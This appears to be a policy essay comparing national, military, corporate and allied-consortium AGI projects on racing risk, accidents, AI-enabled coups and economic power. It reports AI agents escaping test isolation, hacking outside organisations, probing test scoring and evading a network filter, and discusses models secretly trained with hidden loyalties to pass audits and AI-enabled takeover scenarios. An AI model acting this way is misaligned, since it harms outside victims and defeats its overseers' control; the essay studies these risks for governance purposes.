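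These results support centralisation only if it does not make the remaining rivals more hostile. Suppose a national project replaced four American companies and left one foreign competitor, while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1. The chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 50 per cent if no team knew any team's capabilities, and would hardly change if every team knew them all. A consortium that reduced the number of teams to two without increasing enmity would lower the risk much more. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams partly because merging can build trust, but a merger within one country might well reduce trust between countries.

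The model leaves out regulators and assumes that all teams have the same preferences and consider a disaster equally bad. It therefore shows only how much danger rivalry could create even if the controllers were equally cautious, not whether a company or a general would be more cautious by nature.

### When rivals can hold back together

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate, representing progress in alignment research or institutions. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

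The firms race if this risk is low but keep to the threshold if it is high. They do so without any government telling them to, because each knows that racing could destroy its own business. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint more likely, so governments would have an advantage if they really are more patient than companies.

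But the risk that firms would tolerate can be very high. For example, suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year, and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that the firms would prefer restraint only if racing carried at least a 10 per cent risk of disaster a year. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

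Their result on secrecy seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, restraint becomes harder, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Information helps in their model because firms can respond to each other's moves. AI companies can too, so the later model is probably the better guide on this point. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly describes firms that want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, each may wait for the other to give up first.

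Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that people in a laboratory game also responded to what their opponents did. Participants played in pairs, and the main analysis included 338 people. They repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

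The researchers predicted that people facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent would be more careful than people facing 60 per cent, but found no difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, but despite the paper's title, the evidence for this is weaker because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how willing people are to endanger others.

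### What the companies did in 2026

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped a commitment to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the full-information case in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a developer can be safe without losing the race only when it is well ahead.

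That summer, several companies' models attacked real organisations during tests. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the software platform Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

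On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package published by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Neither company had intended an attack, but both had given dangerous systems a route to the outside world and took days or months to tell the public.

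The companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it was preparing to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

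In September OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing or otherwise running its most capable models with access to tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

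OpenAI shelved a finished model without a legal order, even though doing so was costly. This counts against the idea that companies will always release whatever they can sell. But the long pauses came after agents had broken out, and the company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. By the start of December it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The incidents also directly threatened OpenAI's reputation, so the pauses do not show what a company would do about a risk that fell almost entirely on other people.

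### The nuclear record

In 1942, during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat and setting fire to the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, described the episode in an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Teller later had the physicist Emil Konopinski examine it in more detail. Bethe said he had no doubts left by the time of the Trinity test in July 1945.

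Compton may have been less certain. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of igniting the atmosphere at slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus gives a different version of Buck's article, in which Compton would proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first figure implies almost 800 expected deaths and the second about 7,000. Bethe disputed the story, saying that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance of igniting the atmosphere.

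This is a fairly encouraging example of a military project. Its scientists raised the concern themselves, investigated it during a war and reached the right answer. Compton reportedly said that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But the people whose lives were at stake knew nothing about the question. The physicists also had a specific reaction to calculate. They assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, and still found that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction produced it. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence.

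On 1 March 1954, the American Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT, about three times the expected amount, according to a post in the discussion *How much risk with first nuclear explosion test?* The weapons scientists had made a serious mistake by assuming that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would contribute very little. It produced much of the extra fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

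The Los Alamos laboratory designed the Bravo bomb when it belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so civilian control did not prevent the error. The scientists made it despite knowing much more about nuclear reactions than anyone knows about how a large AI model works inside. Their mistake is a reason to distrust any controller that is confident about a new kind of system before testing it, especially if the test could cause the disaster.

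The armed forces have also had many accidents with finished weapons. A Defense Department list covers 32 serious ones between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps. Bombers also crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, where the conventional explosives in some of their bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which suggests that some of the safety devices worked, but a government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one at Goldsboro.

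In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories about such accidents. The optimistic theory holds that an organisation can operate dangerous technology very reliably if its leaders prioritise safety, add backup systems, train people well and learn from mistakes. The pessimistic theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct a fault. Sagan thought nuclear weapons should be an easy case for the optimistic theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, but he found that the evidence fitted the pessimistic theory better.

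Some of his examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the warning into an order to launch, and nuclear-armed fighters were preparing to take off when an officer stopped them. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, staff went ahead with a scheduled missile test at the height of the crisis, although crews had put nuclear warheads on other missiles there. A Soviet observer could have mistaken the test for an attack.

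Sagan also found that extra safeguards can create new dangers. The bomber that crashed in Greenland had been flying near the Thule radar station so its crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. If one of the plane's bombs had exploded there, the explosion might have looked to commanders exactly like a Soviet attack. Military units also had reasons to hide mistakes, since an honest report could damage careers, and secrecy kept outsiders from learning enough to challenge the units.

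Sagan's findings are relevant to AI because a project can take risks that none of its leaders chose. The companies' badly configured tests in 2026 resemble his cases, so the findings are not specific to the armed forces. A military AI project would probably have better discipline and physical security than a company, but it might learn more slowly from its mistakes. Hugging Face was able to publicise the July attack on its systems, whereas classification might have prevented the victim of a military accident from saying anything.

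### What the US government says about slowing down

A national project would take orders from whichever government is in office, and the present one does not want to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow development.

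Trump replied that a smart president was all the country needed to control AI. He also declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. Later that month he promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press. So the heads of several private companies were publicly asking for a slower pace, and the elected government refused. Asking is much easier than slowing down alone, and critics suspect that the established companies want rules that protect them from new competitors. Even so, a state takeover in September 2026 would have given the final decision to the side less willing to slow down.

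Aschenbrenner's case for a national project relies on the state using part of its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and his co-authors object that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They note that its mass firing of recently hired federal staff in early 2025 removed most of the government's AI employees, including people working on safety.

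The government's actions have been less consistent than its statements. Officials were more cautious than Anthropic when they restricted Fable 5, but they were responding to a familiar kind of security problem. The episode does not show that they would stop a profitable or militarily useful system because it might escape control. A later president could also completely change a state project's approach to risk, which is a source of hope but also a weakness in the case for such a project.

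### Vetoes in a consortium

No allied consortium has built frontier AI, so it has no safety record to compare with the others. Its main advantage would be that several governments would have to agree before it did something dangerous. Without such a rule, the least cautious developer may decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If they judge independently and any of them can release it, the chance that at least one will is 41 per cent. If a release instead needs approval from six of nine governments, each judging independently with the same chance of error, the chance of a mistaken release falls below 0.01 per cent.

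The real improvement would be much smaller, because the governments would not judge independently. They would probably read the same test results from the same company and hear the same arguments from the United States. A veto is most useful if the government holding it has its own experts and enough access to the system to notice what the others have missed. A veto also protects only against the consortium's own mistakes, since an outside company could still release a similar system unless the members stopped it.

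A voting rule that prevents a reckless launch can also prevent a necessary halt. Suppose a training run has become dangerous, and each of the consortium's nine governments independently has a 60 per cent chance of recognising this. If stopping the run requires six votes, the consortium will stop it only 48 per cent of the time, less often than one government with the same judgement would alone. If continuing requires six votes, any four governments can stop the run, and the consortium will stop it 90 per cent of the time.

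Requiring broad agreement therefore makes the consortium cautious or reckless, depending on whether work stops or continues when its members disagree. Forethought's plan would require broad agreement to deploy a model but would let the American majority decide whether to stop a training run. A safer treaty would stop training automatically after each stage unless the members voted to continue. It would also let a smaller group, or even one member, order a short pause in an emergency.

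If pauses were easy to start, a government could threaten to stop the project to get a larger share of the profits, and repeated stoppages might let a less careful competitor catch up. A pause might also delay urgent work, such as releasing a system that could repair software before criminals attacked it. The treaty could limit these problems by making an emergency pause expire after a week or two unless more governments voted to extend it. Members would then need technical staff ready to examine the evidence in that time.

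## How each choice affects the risk of a seizure of power

A project that avoids every accident could still be dangerous, because an AI that reliably obeys its controller will also obey one who breaks the law. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, whose comparison of one Western project with several came up earlier, studied this danger with Lukas Finnveden in the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson explained the argument in a long podcast interview, Filan's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

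### Why coups have needed so many people

Davidson describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government, often within days. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but executive coups less well. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

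Either kind of plotter needs help. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the generals already support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to believe it and side with the plotters. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, as long as they don't know that their colleagues do too.

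The new rulers then need people to run the country. After one coup in Ghana, according to Davidson, discontent became so widespread that the officers gave power back to a more democratic government.

If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a leader would no longer need an ideology that attracted supporters, or have to avoid orders that would disgust them. Human supporters can also change their minds years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime could much more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal, so AI might make a dictatorship both easier to start and longer lasting.

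### Three routes to a coup

A leader could openly order AI systems built to obey only that leader. Davidson told Filan that current law might allow the US government to program military robots to follow the president's instructions, whereas human soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be. Opponents with an equally good AI could not install it in the robots, because the government would control the hardware.

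Seizing power with obedient military robots is easiest in a military project, where the same chain of command could train the model, put it into weapons and give the orders. A chief executive could hardly persuade an army to buy robots that openly obeyed the company. But a company could sell the president robots that obeyed the president, so keeping AI development private would not prevent a presidential coup. A consortium could ban building loyalty to one person or country into its models, as Forethought's draft treaty does. But each member would still command its own army, and might build obedient robots with an older or weaker model outside the consortium's control.

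Someone who could not demand loyalty openly might have developers train a model to appear neutral, perhaps until a crisis, while secretly serving that person. Davidson thinks the staff who shape a model's personality late in training are in the best position to do this. If they could see the tests their colleagues use to check the model, they could also train it to pass them. He suggests keeping the two teams apart.

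A chief executive would need this kind of secrecy much more than a president would, and would risk exposure for years. Employees might notice the model's secret loyalty, or investigators might find the training records. If a copy of the weights survived, someone could detect the loyalty five years later with a better test. The plotters would also have to gain control of the weapons. Davidson thinks hundreds of specialised systems, rather than one general model, would probably run the drones and robots directly. The disloyal model would have to help design those systems with faults that military reviewers, already worried about Chinese infiltration, would miss.

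A military project could maintain secrecy more easily, because classification would keep most outside experts away. In a consortium, specialists from several countries could look for hidden loyalties in the models if the treaty let them see the training process. But employees from more countries would also have a chance to insert a hidden loyalty. Forethought's proposed consortium would hire an existing company to train its models, so the people best placed to hide a loyalty might be the same as today.

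Filan suggested, as a reason for hope, that a company that created a secretly loyal AI ought to worry that the AI was deceiving the company and had its own aims. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outside auditors and would have taught the model to pass only the auditors' tests. He did agree that plotters would probably need to spread their AI through the armed forces faster than their competitors, which would worry anyone who took misalignment seriously. So fear of misalignment offers some protection, but very little against reckless executives.

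Plotters could also use AI that nobody else has. A company gets exclusive access by default, since it can use a new model before releasing it. A head of state would have to intervene heavily in the company's work to get the same access, but under a national project most of that intervention would already have happened. Davidson is unsure whether exclusive access would be enough for a coup by itself. He thinks the plotters would most likely ask the AI how to get systems loyal to them into the army and other important institutions. With a very advanced AI, they might instead design new weapons and build them in a few automated factories, without needing the regular army.

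The consortium Forethought proposes would keep its most advanced models from outsiders just as a national project would, because it aims for a monopoly on AGI. It would guard against a seizure of power by letting several governments use and inspect the same models. But the draft treaty does not promise members equal use of unreleased models. If only the host country and the contractor could use a new model for its first few months, the other members might learn of a plot too late.

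### What changes when there is only one project

In Forethought's study of centralisation, Hadshar and Davidson argue that merging Western AI development into one project would concentrate power in three ways. The merger would remove competitors, who have the expertise to recognise abuse and a motive to expose it. Customers could no longer move to another American company if the project's models started to favour its leaders. The project would also have more computers and staff than any single company had before.

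A single project would probably also leave people outside it with worse AI. Competing companies have to sell good models quickly and at reasonable prices or they lose customers, but a single project could keep its best models for itself. Courts, journalists and opposition parties would then have weaker tools for investigating the people in charge.

A single project would also be closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI project to work closely with the US government, but the president and senior officials have limited time and could supervise one project much more closely than five. Closer supervision would make abuse by the project's managers harder, but it would also make them less independent of the president.

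Having more companies also means having more chief executives who might attempt a coup. Five companies are safer than one only if the other four can detect an attempt and are strong enough to resist it. They might not be strong enough if an intelligence explosion put one company several months ahead. Competition does not help much if all five sell obedient systems to the same president. Having several projects therefore protects better against hidden loyalties than against open ones.

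The risk of a seizure of power depends on whether the project has a monopoly as well as on who owns it. If the government gave a private company a monopoly, that company would have no domestic competitors to watch it and would probably become very close to the government. A national project that left companies free to train frontier models would concentrate power less. A consortium with a monopoly would still remove competitors and restrict access, but it would have to answer to several governments instead of one.

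### Is a military project the most dangerous?

The case against a military project is that it would put the most capable AI and the means of killing people under one command. When the armed forces buy a model from someone else, the supplier can at least object to some uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Soldiers can also refuse orders now, but automation would remove that check. Davidson notes that the military has already resisted Trump when he wanted its help against certain protests.

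Aschenbrenner replies in Situational Awareness that the American armed forces could already seize power or kill almost every civilian in the country. Americans rely on laws, courts and a lawful chain of command to prevent this, and nobody suggests giving several companies their own nuclear weapons as a counterweight. He also worries that unvetted employees at an AI company could misuse a model without their managers noticing.

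Companies lack many of the restraints that apply to an army. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that they could acquire advanced cyberweapons and intelligence tools comparable to a state's, without democratic checks on their use. A company might gain power over the state without planning to if the government came to depend on its systems for critical operations. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that corporate boards were not designed to control political power and have not been tested at it. A chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it, or ignore it once AGI existed.

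But the same Forethought paper considers a company less likely than a government-led project to end up ruling the world. The company's home government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. Forethought expects such a takeover to lead to a government project anyway, but one that officials designed in a hurry and without other countries. Even people who would rather leave AI with companies therefore have a good reason to plan the safeguards early.

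Lawful command mostly protects a country from generals who disobey the elected government. Yet mature democracies have been more vulnerable to executive coups than to military ones, and a US president who attempted one would already command the military. Aschenbrenner's reply therefore addresses the risk from a company's chief executive or a disloyal general much better than the risk from a president. Congress and the courts could still oppose the president, but they depend on soldiers and officials to respect their decisions.

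A military project is probably the worst of the three options if the main danger is a president who wants to stay in power illegally. It may be better than a poorly supervised company if the main danger is the company's chief executive. A civilian national project would be somewhat safer than a military one, since the agency holding the weights could refuse a military request. This would help only if the president could not quickly replace the people who refused.

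None of these projects controls everything the armed forces do. If the army replaces most of its soldiers with robots bought from contractors, the president could have an obedient army without a military AGI project. The rules for those robots may matter as much as who trains the most advanced model.

### Are coalitions of democracies safer?

Forethought's argument for a coalition assumes that governments fearing domination by each other will demand checks before they join, and that the median democratic leader is less likely to want a dictatorship than one chosen at random.

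The second premise is easier to test with numbers. Suppose that each of nine leaders has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to rule without consent, and that these chances are independent. Five of them are then extremely unlikely to want to. But democracies often face the same economic crises and political movements at the same time. To represent this, suppose that one decade in ten, on average, is a bad one, and that each leader's chance is 55 per cent in a bad decade and 5 per cent otherwise. The average is still 10 per cent.

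| Who wants to rule without consent | Leaders independent | Leaders affected by the same events |
|---|---|---|
| One particular leader | 10% | 10% |
| At least five of the nine | 0.09% | 6.2% |
| At least one of the nine | 61% | 43% |

If five leaders would have to cooperate to misuse the AI, a coalition is safer than one country, but the advantage is much smaller when the same events affect them all. A coalition is much more dangerous if any one leader can misuse the AI alone, for example because every member has a complete copy of the weights. Forethought's consortium would be in between, because the United States could make ordinary decisions alone but would need other countries' support for major ones.

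The assumption that few democratic leaders want to become dictators also needs better evidence. Forethought calls the desire fairly unusual but gives no figures. In 2025 Davidson said many commentators believed that democratic checks were already weakening substantially in the United States, which would have most of the votes in the consortium. The desire might also become more common among leaders, because more people who want that kind of power might run for office once they understood that the winner would help control superintelligence.

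Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives some evidence about voters. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. The paper uses this to argue that a project run by all countries might be more likely to become authoritarian than one run by democracies. The comparison gives that argument some support, but nearly a third is still a lot of people, and their answers show what they might accept from a leader, not what their leaders want.

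Forethought makes a second argument for preferring democracies to a worldwide government. Replacing one ruler with a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison is a good way to show how much worse autocracy would be than either alternative, but it gives much less weight to the people of India or Nigeria, who would have no vote over a project that might become their government.

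The premise that governments would demand checks is more convincing, at least before the project succeeds. The allies have something to offer and an obvious reason to limit American control. However, governments can protect themselves from each other without protecting their citizens. Nine governments might all welcome better surveillance at home and agree not to interfere with each other's use of it. The draft treaty commits countries not to use AI to persecute people on their own soil, but it does not explain how anyone would verify compliance.

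If one member of an allied consortium became authoritarian, the other governments could still object, even if that member's domestic opponents were already in prison or out of office. This is probably the best reason to expect a consortium to be safer, but it only holds if the allies have some power that the authoritarian member cannot take away.

### Safeguards, and how a leader could cancel them

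Hadshar and Davidson propose separating the training of frontier models from the business of selling them. A central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The project would have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, perhaps more than five. These companies would adapt the models to follow instructions and do particular jobs, and then sell access to them. The law could also ban the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in media companies.

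This would prevent a race between American companies to pre-train larger models, while letting them compete for customers and examine the project's work. But the project would still have very capable systems before anyone else, because it could not test a model properly without adapting it for some tasks, and it might use AI systems for its own research. The companies might also give the models dangerous abilities when adapting them. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused in August 2026, usually happens after pre-training.

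A later government could cancel this division by letting the project sell products or by refusing to share the next model. Hadshar and Davidson admit that such safeguards are weaker than competition, because a company must compete to survive, while a monopoly follows these rules only as long as someone enforces them. They have not seen a plan that is close to strong enough. Companies that had already received weights could keep using them, and they would have money and a strong commercial reason to challenge the government in court. This protection would fade as their models became outdated.

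Congress could require military AI to refuse illegal orders, even from the president. Davidson's interview shows why refusal might not be enough. If a tenth of military robots secretly served a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that tenth could win. The loyal robots might have to defend Congress or the courts, and engineers would have to decide in advance how a robot should recognise the lawful government when both sides claimed to be it.

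A president could try to repeal the law or just ignore it. Congress would have more influence if the project's funding expired every year, since the president would then need Congress's approval to continue. This works only while the project needs the money, so Congress should not let it keep its own revenue. The plan by Harris and Harris to let the project carry over unspent funds would also weaken Congress's influence.

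Courts act more slowly than Congress can, and only after someone who knows about the abuse brings a case, which is difficult if the evidence is classified. Judges also rely on the executive branch to enforce their decisions. One answer would be to give a court one of the keys needed to use the AI for domestic surveillance or policing, so that the system would not work without a judge's approval. The president could then remove the safeguard only by replacing the judge or bypassing the key requirement, and either would be harder to hide than ignoring a court order.

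Audits could find a hidden loyalty in a model, but the usual method of questioning the model and studying its answers is unreliable. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that such audits caught few of the loyalties that researchers had put into models, even when the auditors knew whom the model was meant to serve. Checking the training data worked much better, so an auditor who sees only the finished model is likely to miss a loyalty.

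The project's leaders could later dismiss the auditors, delete the records or lock away the weights. The law could make this harder by requiring the project to deposit encrypted copies of its models and training data with an independent body as it produced them. New auditors with better tests could then examine old models, so a plotter could never be sure of escaping detection. The copies would also give thieves another target, and auditing would not stop a president who openly ordered the AI to obey.

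Requiring the consent of several states offers some protection against that president, who cannot dismiss a foreign government. In Forethought's plan, the founders would also have kill switches, and nobody could decrypt the stored weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These barriers would be more useful than a promise to consult allies, but they are far from certain to work. Forethought requires this protection for the weights only if it is technically feasible, and half of the computers would be in the United States, where soldiers could try to disconnect the switches.

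The allies would also have to use their power early. Switching off the data centres would stop the project's research, but it would not stop armed robots that carried their own copies of a model. A treaty meant to prevent a coup would have to cover such weapons before any member built many of them.

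## Who would hold the economic power

A project that controlled AGI could gain power over people without using force. If AI did most of the work people are now paid to do, most people would depend for their income on whoever owned the AI, or on a government strong enough to tax the owner.

### From wages to ownership

Suppose a business pays an accountant $80,000 a year, and an AI system can do the same job for $5,000 worth of electricity and computer time. If several companies sell such systems, they will undercut each other until the price is close to $5,000. The business will save about $75,000, and competition will eventually make it pass most of that on to its customers. A sole supplier could charge $70,000 and keep $65,000 of it, because the business would still save money by switching. The accountant loses the job in either case. Unemployed accountants might offer to work for $40,000,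 which would force even a sole supplier to lower its price, but they could not compete for long with an AI that did the job much better.

Workers in rich countries receive very roughly 60 per cent of national income as pay. If AI did half of their work and its owners collected what employers used to spend on those wages, about 30 per cent of national income would move from workers to owners. Competition between AI suppliers would return much of this money to the public through lower prices, although people without wages would still need another income. For customers, the number of suppliers may matter more than who owns them. A national project with a monopoly could charge foreign businesses the full $70,000, and a consortium could do the same to businesses outside its member states.

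In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a significant fraction of workers would probably need long-term income support, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He suggested funding this with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. The evidence of lost jobs is still limited. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 is about 20 per cent below its 2024 peak. He also quotes Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who suspects that some firms blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons.

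### How large the companies are now

Anthropic is the easiest company to measure because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times the figure a year earlier, and about $17 billion of that came in the third quarter, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Of its $104 billion net loss, $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly because the company's valuation had risen.

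The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), which carries the Financial Times's account, reports that 980 million Anthropic shares were sold at $83 each, for $81 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives the same price and adds that the seven founders sold more than 23 million of those shares, worth about $1.9 billion. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale.

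Estimates of Anthropic's total value differ. The Irish Times put it at $1.3 trillion when the shares closed at about $97 on the first day, but A News put it at $1.4 trillion and WGCU at about $1.5 trillion at the lower price of $83. These figures imply 13 to 18 billion shares, probably because only some of them count options and convertible notes.

OpenAI's figures are less reliable because it has postponed its stock market listing, probably until 2027, so outsiders can't yet check them against a prospectus. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Lichtenberg reports that Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. xAI is now part of the much larger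 SpaceX, which listed in June. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their total revenue is a poor measure of what they earn from frontier AI.

These companies are still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, or about 0.06 per cent of the world's roughly $120 trillion output. Much of that money will go to other companies. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

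### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, without any treaty or election giving it that role. They call the argument speculative and still in progress.

The argument starts from the assumption that developers can make AGI do what they intend. Someone would have to write the rules it follows, and the project's governing board would probably decide what to do whenever those rules were unclear or needed changing. The board would therefore control the AGI and any later systems it built. If an intelligence explosion soon turned AGI into superintelligence, the project might be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building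 a superintelligence. The project could still choose to give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

The argument assumes that AI progress would be too fast for anyone to respond in time, would last long enough to produce an enormous advantage, and would take place mostly inside the project, with little help from outside suppliers. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough sense of how much the speed matters. It would have to double about eleven times to equal today's world output, which would take eleven years at one doubling a year but less than three if revenue kept growing thirteenfold each year. Neither rate is a forecast, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company's growth slowed in the third quarter.

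The argument could fail for several reasons. Progress might run into bottlenecks, or it might take years for factories, power stations and customers to make use of better AI. If a competitor was only a few months behind, the leading project could not dictate terms to everyone else. Other countries might threaten war or withhold essential parts for making chips until the project shared its model weights. A misaligned AI would also prevent the project from governing the world, because the AI would take over instead.

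The assumption that the project could manage without outsiders looks weakest now, because Anthropic has to buy so much computing capacity from other companies. But AI might eventually design the chips and run the factories, and suppliers would then lose their influence. It would also be harder to stop a consortium than a single country by withholding supplies, because a consortium could include every country needed to make advanced chips.

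MacAskill and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a project that might end up governing should fix each country's voting power in advance, because with AGI a country might rapidly create new citizens, including digital ones, and outvote everyone else. They also suggest giving countries outside the project major benefits and believable promises about their sovereignty. Otherwise, those countries might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

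### Three proposals for a public stake

The main American proposals of 2026 for sharing AI wealth would give nothing directly to people in other countries. The largest, Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, which would give a public fund half of the company. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, a firm with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the fund, so someone who owned 10 per cent of the firm would be left with 5 per cent.

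A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress, with no more than four from one party. The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, directly to Americans or for needs like housing and health care. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the payout would initially come to more than $1,000 a person.

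That payment would be hard to finance. According to Roll Call, the fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so for the fund to collect 5 per cent of the value of its holding in Anthropic, the company would have to pay out 5 per cent of its entire value, or $65 billion a year at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. That is nearly all of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, before paying for chips or staff. Profitable chip makers could contribute more, but the first payments would probably be well below $1,000 unless Congress added money.

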